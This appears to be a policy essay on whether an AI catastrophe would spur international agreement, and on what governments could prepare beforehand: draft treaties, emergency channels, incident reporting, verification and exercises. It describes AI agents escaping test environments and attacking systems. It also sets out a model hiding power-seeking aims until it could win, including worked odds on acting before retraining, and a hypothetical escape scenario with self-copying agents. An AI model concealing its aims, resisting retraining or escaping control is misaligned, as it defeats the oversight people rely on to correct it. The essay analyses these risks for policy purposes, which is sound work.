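But this argument is mostly about misuse and accidents. An attack on a water company could be a severe crisis without being a warning shot about loss of control.

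### Forecasts of an AI disaster

Geoffrey Hinton gave the most specific forecast in an interview with the Guardian on 3 November 2026. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he said (Landymore, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*, 2026). He pointed to AI agents that had recently broken out of test environments and attacked other systems. He expects agents, acting alone or for criminals, to sabotage the energy supply. His comparison with Chernobyl is about scale, not a prediction of a nuclear accident, and he also gave the example of a week-long shutdown of the financial sector (InternetUA, *«На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль»*, 2026).

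Hinton thinks people could recover from such an event and that it would make leaders take notice, though he specified "world leaders other than Trump". That is a large exception, since most frontier AI companies are American. Hinton's timing has also been wrong before. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. American radiology programmes offered a record number of training places in 2025.

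Jen Easterly, who ran the American cybersecurity agency CISA until January 2025, also worries about infrastructure but expects something less dramatic. In November 2025 she said that AI had shortened the time left to fix old weaknesses in infrastructure and financial markets, according to FIA's *Easterly: AI and quantum are reshaping cyber risk* (2025). She told Axios that the long-awaited AI-enabled attack would more likely be "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics" than a new kind of attack. If she is right, people may not recognise an AI disaster when it happens.

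VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, report that more than 50 leaders in government, business and AI all expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the following 18 months. They also quote Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, as saying it was managing money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year. Bridgewater can prepare for a risk of that size without being sure of the number, but it loses money if it prepares for the wrong future. Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, reports that CISA, which is supposed to help prevent such attacks, lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration.

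Some security experts are calmer. Those interviewed in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) think that familiar security measures can largely control hacking by AI agents. IST, an American security think tank, reports in its *Q&A* that many experts at a big industry conference in spring 2026 expected 18 to 24 bad months before defenders caught up. Better defences against hackers would be good news, but they would also make a recoverable crisis less likely to come first. They could prevent the disasters that frighten governments while doing little about a system that nobody can control.

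### Why there might be no warning

Gradual progress in AI does not guarantee that harm will grow gradually, because an AI system that pursued power might hide this until it was strong enough to win. Sailors who plan a mutiny don't begin with a small one, because the captain would lock them up. Their anger can grow steadily for months, yet the captain sees nothing until they take the ship.

To wait successfully, the system would have to hide its aims and judge correctly when it was ready to act. If it overestimated its abilities, it would act too early and probably fail in public. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old assumption that there would be no warning looks weaker now, partly because AI abilities are so uneven and developers keep changing their models.

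Retraining could make waiting a bad strategy for a model that aims to escape control. Suppose it has a 5% chance of succeeding today and would have a 60% chance in a year. If there is only a 5% chance that its developer will leave its aims unchanged until then, waiting gives it a 3% chance of success, so it does better by trying now. Most such attempts would fail, and people would learn from them. But a model that expected its successors to share its aims would have no reason to hurry. The Hugging Face intrusion does not settle whether models would act early, because those agents were looking for test answers, not lasting power.

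A warning could also come too late for governments to act on. Hinton thinks AI systems are close to designing their own successors without human help, according to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). In the earlier example, the first disaster had an 80% chance of being recoverable. If governments then need three years to agree, and the risk of an unrecoverable disaster stays at 5% a year, the chance that they get both a recoverable crisis and enough time to agree is about 69%. If self-improving AI raises that yearly risk to 20%, the chance falls to about 41%.

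The most convincing evidence may come last. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that catching a model clearly defeating security measures to escape would be an adequate warning. But by the time a model could do this, it might already have caused a catastrophe in another way. Earlier signs, such as a model that occasionally writes insecure code, look like ordinary bugs.

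### The debate over warning shots

People who worry about AI have argued about warning shots for years, mostly on internet forums. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (March 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, defined a warning shot as an event that changes the minds of a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, so an alarming event that everyone ignores would not count.

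After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the writer Gwern said that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", according to a commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Nothing very bad has happened yet in a warning shot, so what alarms one person is a minor, easily patched bug to another. The post describes its writer's alarm when a computer first held a convincing conversation, but the writer had already spent years thinking about what this would mean. Someone who had not done that thinking might just have enjoyed the conversation.

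Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt frontier AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he argued that even a disaster would change little, treating Covid-19 as a practice run. After a pandemic that killed millions, he expected reasonable governments to ban research that makes pathogens more dangerous. A ban should have been far easier than restraining AI, because only a few scientists wanted to do this research, while AI has enormous commercial support. Yet he thought advocates of a ban had achieved "approximately nothing".

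One reply gave examples of governments that did act: the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of computers before the year 2000, the American programme that helped former Soviet states secure their nuclear weapons, and the tracking of asteroids. These are good evidence that governments can deal with large dangers. But in the last three cases, governments acted before a disaster, which also suggests that a crisis isn't always necessary.

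Kokotajlo replied that the only viable counterargument he had heard was that a government can be bad at one task and good at a harder one. Since Covid-19 is a single example, he still saw some hope, which he tentatively put at "10%?" A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than anything governments have handled well, so they would have to do better than any government ever has. That answer depends on the task being extremely hard. Someone who thinks testing rules and a modest slowdown would be enough has less reason for pessimism.

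Events since 2022 have weakened Soares's case a little. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous research on pathogens, though the order came five years after the pandemic began and covered only US funding. Another commenter on the 2022 post cited a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The July 2026 letter on pacing looks much like that outcome. A third commenter suggested that a warning shot might persuade the companies to slow down even if policy did not change, and in 2026 they paused some of their work.

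### How governments could misread a crisis

In November 2026 a Microsoft outage interrupted email around the world, the American aviation regulator grounded flights, and a fault affected Chase bank customers. According to VandeHei and Allen, most of these failures seem to have come from efforts to protect systems against future attacks. Brest (2026) notes in *Former acting head of CISA explains recent disruptions* that an outage and an attack can look the same at first. A government could therefore mistake a failed repair for a Chinese attack, or make the opposite mistake.

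*Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out the conditions an event would have to meet to make governments restrain AI. The table summarises how the paper applies these conditions to two kinds of disaster.

| Test | Pandemic caused with AI's help | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves time to act | Doubtful. Governments would be overwhelmed while AI development continued | Probably |
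| Makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops |
| Happens suddenly | Yes | Doubtful, because smaller attacks keep happening |
| Surprises people | Yes | Only if the damage or AI's role is unusually large |
| People blame AI | Doubtful, because its role may be impossible to prove | Probably |
| Turns people against further AI development | Unlikely, because AI would help to fight the disease | Doubtful, because people may want AI defences |

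These tests suit people who want to stop the development of superintelligence. Someone who favoured better defences would not see governments buying them as a failure. The tests also require only that people *believe* AI was responsible, so a crisis that governments misunderstood could still lead to restraint, though the rules might target the wrong danger.

Blaming one company can leave the rest of the industry unchanged. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis a year later, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding. That may have been the right result if Waymo's cars were safer. But if an AI crisis came from a flaw that every frontier model shared, and one company was just unlucky to be hit first, blaming only that company would be a mistake because the other models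 could fail the same way.

If a rival country uses AI in an attack, people are likely to direct their anger at that country, and few would discuss the pace of AI development during the conflict. Even without a rival to blame, developers can fix the visible failure without fixing its cause. Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes a scenario in which companies test their systems and respond to early problems, but a catastrophe happens anyway.

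People can also get used to disasters. The leaders who spoke to VandeHei and Allen expect cyberattacks to become part of daily life in 2027, like the weather. If so, even a large attack might not seem exceptional. People also don't necessarily remember attacks for their technical seriousness. Hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and the attack made little lasting impression outside the security world. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's controls, but it caused petrol queues and panic buying.

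Repeated incidents don't always dull attention. Airlines became much safer over decades because investigators studied each crash and regulators acted on what they found. But planes crash in similar ways, so investigating one crash helps prevent the next. AI models change every few months, and lessons about one may not apply to its successor.

### How a response could backfire

A frightened government may start hiding what it knows. In August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the US Congress made almost all information about nuclear weapons secret by default. The United States stopped sharing it even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb and went on to test its own in 1952. Scientists had persuaded Congress to put a civilian commission in charge, but the commission still spent most of its effort on weapons. If a government took over the most powerful AI models after a crisis, it could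 stop a careless company, but outside researchers would find it harder to check those models, and rival countries would see the project as a military programme.

A crisis could also make countries race faster. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, as Rendall and colleagues report. If an AI attack hit the United States, the programme's supporters would have a plan ready. Rendall and colleagues also worry about war, because AI is harder to count than missiles and rivals may disagree about who is ahead. If each fears the other is about to make a sudden breakthrough, both may be quicker to attack in a crisis.

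Hasty rules can replace one danger with a greater one. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 nuclear reactors within months. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that coal power and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that deaths from air pollution accounted for most of the resulting cost. AI researchers worry about a similar loss of public trust. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, said that nearly everyone in the field agrees AI must not have a "Chernobyl moment", according to Spider's Web's *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), a Polish report on a conference in Beijing. Public anger might stop useful medical systems but not secret military ones.

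Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Congress did not end this until 2015. By then, a government oversight board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An AI disaster could justify similar monitoring of what people ask AI models or run on their own computers. Some monitoring might be necessary to stop a terrorist from designing a virus, which would make it harder to agree on limits.

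Niall Ferguson's warning about decisions made in alarm fits these examples, but not every crisis. Frightened governments also set up the hotline in 1963 and supported their banks in 2008. Both measures were sensible, and officials already had proposals or institutions to use. Alarm seems most dangerous when politicians have to invent a response in a few days.

### Hoping for a disaster and waiting for one

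The unnamed chief executive in Stuart Russell's story may have preferred a disaster like Chernobyl to the alternatives without wanting one, just as a doctor might think that only a mild heart attack will make a patient stop smoking. But the people who would die in an AI disaster have not agreed to serve as a warning, and most of them would have had no part in building AI.

The difference between ranking and hoping matters in practice when somebody could prevent the smaller disaster. Suppose a company can install a filter that stops terrorists from using its model to design a virus but does nothing about loss of control. Someone who thought the world needed a shock might be tempted to leave it out. That would trade probable deaths for a speculative political benefit, and nobody can choose how large a disaster will be or whether people will recover from it.

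Expecting a crisis can also become an excuse for delay. Chesterman and Hall, who served together on the UN's advisory body on AI, argue in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) that building safeguards before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards. They want governments to act before public concern fades, and write that "we will already have failed" if countries begin serious work only after the first crisis.

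Simon Chesterman has also written that major change in global institutions "requires crisis", which is hard to reconcile with that appeal. Part of the answer may be that he and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, would start with a coalition of willing countries rather than universal agreement, and let the United States and China join later. This avoids waiting for the two powers, but it leaves most frontier development outside the coalition until they join. Their argument about cost is a convincing reason to act early, but it doesn't show that the major powers will do so.

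### Multiplying the steps

Nobody has measured how likely a crisis is to lead to agreement. The numbers below are invented, and only show how the steps combine. Each is the chance of a step happening if all the earlier steps have happened.

1. There is a 70% chance that a recoverable crisis comes before an unrecoverable one.
2. There is a 50% chance that governments read it as a shared danger.
3. There is a 40% chance that both the United States and China then change course.
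4. There is a 30% chance that a workable agreement follows.

Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps gives 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.042, or about 4%. If each probability were ten percentage points higher, the result would be about 10%.

The result also changes if someone estimates each step separately and overlooks what they have in common. Suppose relations between the United States and China are equally likely to be good or bad when the crisis comes, and that they affect all the last three steps.

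| Step | Good relations | Bad relations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments read the crisis as a shared danger | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Both powers change course | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| A workable agreement follows | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| All three happen | 28% | 0.2% | 14.1% |

Each step has the same average probability as before, but all three now happen together 14% of the time instead of 6%. Multiplying by the 70% chance of a recoverable crisis gives a total of about 10%, nearly all of it from the case in which relations are good.

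There could also be several crises. With the original numbers, allowing up to three crises instead of one would raise the total to about 9%, if each new crisis had a 70% chance of coming before an unrecoverable one. If people grew used to disasters, and each crisis halved the chance that they would read the next one correctly, the total would be about 6%. With the linked steps in the table, allowing up to three crises would give about 17%, assuming that relations stayed either good or bad throughout.

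Governments might reach an agreement on AI without a crisis, so none of these figures is the overall chance of one. Washington and Beijing began talking in 2026 after a frightening new model, before anyone had died. Letting a disaster happen in the hope of an agreement looks even worse given these figures, because with the original numbers, a crisis that has already happened leads to a workable agreement only 6% of the time.

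## What can be prepared before a crisis

Chatham House argues that in a crisis, governments mostly use plans that already exist. If so, governments that want a good response to an AI disaster have to prepare it beforehand. Much of the history fits this argument. The 1986 nuclear conventions and the partial test ban, for example, both built on earlier work.

But plans also existed in some of the cases that failed. A draft inspection system for biological weapons was already finished when the anthrax letters were sent, and the letters did not revive it. A plan saves time once governments want to act, but does much less to make them want to. In the invented figures for the four steps from crisis to agreement, preparation might raise the chance that governments read a crisis as a shared danger from 50% to 60%, and the chance that a workable agreement follows from 30% to 50%. The combined chance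 of all four steps would double, from about 4% to about 8%, even if the two powers were no more willing to change course.

### Draft agreements

Chatham House wants governments to write "off-the-shelf" agreements in calm times. These agreements would settle the main duties and the wording, and leave harder questions, such as who pays, for later. The text would be divided into separate parts, so that officials could use the part on biological weapons without reopening the part on banks.

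Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases had replaced CFCs because they don't damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. The United States had led the drafting of an amendment years before enough countries were ready to accept it, and informal talks let governments try out positions without committing themselves. No disaster prompted the agreement. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, and the Montreal Protocol already had a fund and trade rules. Kigali shows that a draft helps when politics changes, but it is little evidence about crises, and AI has no comparable treaty to amend.

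The most detailed published draft for AI comes from Nate Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these main terms:

- **Control:** The United States and China form an executive council, and each has a veto. A technical body can change the limits at once in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's approval.
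- **Training:** Nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- **Chips:** Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- **Research:** Countries ban research that would make general AI models much more capable or much cheaper to train.
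- **Enforcement:** Members start with diplomacy and sanctions, and may go on to disrupt a project that threatens to build superintelligence.

People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Sixteen H100 chips running at half speed would pass the lower limit in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the upper limit, so a small group could not quickly train a large model in secret.

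The research ban exists because better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability each year to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take little more than 10²² in four years, and the limits would stop working.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the will to sign the draft agreement now, and suggest building up to it in stages. It would require both powers to give up something they consider vital, which none of the successful agreements after past crises did. The draft may also be going out of date. It mostly controls training, because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. Once models can do that research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which is harder.

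*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a draft treaty based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Researchers can write such drafts without government help, but Chatham House wants states to agree on the core of a draft in advance. A smaller draft on reporting escaped agents and securing test environments would probably help in more kinds of crisis.

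### Emergency channels

The US–China channel for AI incidents, announced in September 2026, is modelled on the 1963 US–Soviet hotline. Chatham House favours private contacts of this kind because talks among many countries are too slow for an emergency. The two governments running the channel would need engineers on the line as well as diplomats, because a political leader cannot explain how to recognise a copy of an escaped AI agent.

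A channel also needs someone willing to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test calls and a duty to respond within an hour would make a refusal to answer harder to excuse.

### Reporting incidents

Reports give governments a chance to spot a pattern before it becomes a crisis. Companies write them, and regulators or security agencies collect them. Several duties exist or are on the way:

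| Rule | What developers report | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | The EU has postponed its high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most powerful general models | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | In force |
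| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| White House demand | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | Officials began designing a process in October |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's delay, which the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) describes, probably means Article 73 applies to little for now.

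These laws can miss the incidents that matter most as warnings. Under California's law, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so the state said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public cannot request the reports that companies file, though the state must publish a summary starting in 2027 (CalMatters, 2025).

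American security agencies published broader guidance in October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that it covers any significant action that an agent takes without being instructed to and that breaks its operator's controls, even if no outsider is harmed. It also covers near misses. The Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly qualify, but the guidance is voluntary.

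A short reporting deadline achieves little if the company does not notice the incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. California's deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, so most of that delay would not have counted.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about failures. Hoefer points out that a candid report that helps engineers prevent the next failure also helps plaintiffs prove what the company knew. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises a discussion among 36 experts who saw problems with every approach. Compulsory systems can produce reports written only to satisfy the rules, while voluntary ones miss serious harm. The paper recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents,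 voluntary ones for near misses, and a trusted intermediary that removes names before sharing the lessons.

A shared severity scale would help officials abroad judge how serious an AI incident is, but the United States and China don't have one. The IAEA's scale for nuclear events runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. It covers failed safeguards as well as harm, so an event that hurts nobody can still be rated 3. An AI scale would need to do the same, because the Hugging Face agents did modest damage but got past many controls. Early ratings can still mislead, as when Japan first rated the Fukushima disaster 4 and raised it to 7 a month later.

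### Investigating together

Chatham House recommends joint investigations so that countries agree on what caused a crisis. It cites December 2024, when Britain and the EU jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat. But agreement among allies does not persuade the country they accuse, and after an AI incident the rival country's acceptance matters most.

Aviation has a better model, in which the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation and the countries that designed and built the plane may take part. When a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, American investigators helped, but China had not published a final report three years later. Specialists from rival states can therefore work together, but one government can still withhold the conclusions.

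Under the American guidance, companies should keep logs that nobody can secretly alter and should reconstruct what their AI agents did. No agreement yet gives Chinese investigators access to an American company's logs, or the reverse.

AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could supply the investigators. Chatham House proposes giving them a formal role in crises and basing rapid-response teams in their international network. China was not a founding member, so the network could help allies act quickly but might not convince Beijing. The institutes also depend on companies' goodwill for early access to models. The Future Society therefore suggests that the institutes diagnose the problem and leave orders and penalties to regulators.

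### Verification tools

Inspectors need ways to check a data centre without copying its secrets. The operator could declare the work its chips have done, and inspectors could rerun a random sample. If 1% of the declared work were false, checking 300 pieces would catch at least one false piece about 95% of the time. This method cannot reveal chips that the operator never declared, so Scher and colleagues would also track new chips from the factory and use intelligence agencies to find existing ones.

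Another method is to connect chips with slow cables, so that they can run a finished model but not train one, which usually needs much faster links. Future training methods might need less bandwidth, which would make this limit less effective. Scher and colleagues think today's remote monitoring has too many security flaws to rely on, and would start with inspectors on site. Governments would have to pay for better tools before a crisis, because few companies will buy equipment that no law requires.

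### Exercises and company plans

Exercises show where a plan fails. RAND's players wanted incompatible responses to the same attack depending on whom they blamed, which suggests practising attribution before retaliation. In 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA ran two exercises on AI incidents with companies, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information voluntarily. The Future Society notes that exercises are compulsory and routine in aviation and nuclear safety, while many organisations have never tested their plans for AI.

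*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds a similar weakness in frontier AI companies' safety policies. The policies list the model abilities that require a company to add safeguards or hold back a model, but they focus on the company's own decisions and neglect how it would work with others if prevention failed. For example, they have no clear response to a model that can copy itself to outside computers but cannot improve itself.

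Other fields settle more in advance. Under WHO rules, a government has 48 hours to assess an urgent health event and another 24 to report it if it could become an international emergency. The IAEA's scale gives nuclear officials a common vocabulary. In the United States, each sector of critical infrastructure has a designated federal agency that brings owners and operators together.

Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if–then" plans for the same scenarios. If three companies all planned to send their customers to a fourth during a shutdown, the registry could reveal that the fourth would be overwhelmed. No such registry exists. Companies tend to prepare too little because each bears the cost of its own preparation while everyone shares the benefit. They might also break their promises, as most players did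 in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment when the danger threshold was uncertain. Mengesha suggests that companies put up money that they lose if they fail to act.

### The first 72 hours

Suppose AI agents escape from an American company's internal test, copy themselves to rented servers in several countries and disrupt payments at banks in Shanghai, Frankfurt and Chicago. Nobody intended this, and the company does not notice for six hours that its agents are missing.

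| Hours | Without the arrangements | With the arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Each bank alerts its own regulator. Chinese officials trace the traffic to American servers and suspect an attack. The company's lawyers advise it to wait for more facts. | The company reports a severe loss of control. An AI security institute connects its report with those from the banks. |
| 12–24 | Washington knows nothing about the test and denies any involvement. Beijing does not believe it. | Washington alerts Beijing through the incident channel and explains how to recognise the agents. Cloud providers isolate the copies and save them as evidence. |
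| 24–48 | Cloud providers delete infected servers, along with the logs. China publicly blames the United States and blocks some American services. | Chinese engineers find more copies. Specialists from both countries and Singapore examine the saved logs. |
| 48–72 | The company confesses. To Beijing this looks like a cover story, and little evidence is left to test it. | The specialists publish a preliminary account. Officials take out a draft agreement on test environments and reporting. |

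The better version depends on the company reporting within hours and on Washington telling a rival about an embarrassing failure. Rules can make both more likely but cannot guarantee either. The problem must also be detected quickly, because a two-month delay like the one in Philadelphia would leave China to draw its own conclusions. Even the better version leads only to a modest draft that does not restrict the race to build stronger models.

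### Objections to preparing

Having plans did not ensure a good response to Covid-19. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, compiled by researchers, ranked the United States first and Britain second for preparedness, yet both had many more deaths per person than countries such as Japan and South Korea. In 2016, a British exercise called Cygnus found that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, but the government did not publish the report until 2020.

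Preparation arguably works when it changes what people can do. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea changed its law so that officials could approve new tests in an emergency. It approved its first commercial Covid-19 test in early February 2020, within about two weeks of its first case. This is a good argument for exercises and clear legal powers, but it concerns one country and does not show that prepared countries will cooperate with one another.

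Rivals may also refuse to share a full account of an accident, because it could reveal how advanced their models are. The arrangements would therefore have to require little at first, such as a warning and the information needed to stop the agents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion that could lead to war. Each had a selfish reason to do so, because the other might mistake an accident for an attack. A country would have the same reason to report an escaped agent that reached a rival's banks, but not one that its developer caught before anyone abroad noticed.

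Governments can abuse emergency powers. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. Chatham House would tie emergency powers over AI to triggers defined in advance, with court oversight and public disclosure. An automatic expiry date would also help. Supporters of preparing these powers in advance can reply that a frightened government will probably take them anyway, with fewer limits if nobody has written any. American officials took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 without publishing detailed reasons.

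The worry is greater with the superintelligence draft, which would require tracking researchers and might let officials disable chips remotely. Scher and colleagues answer that racing ahead is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Their answer is convincing only if you think superintelligence may come soon and its owners could control it.
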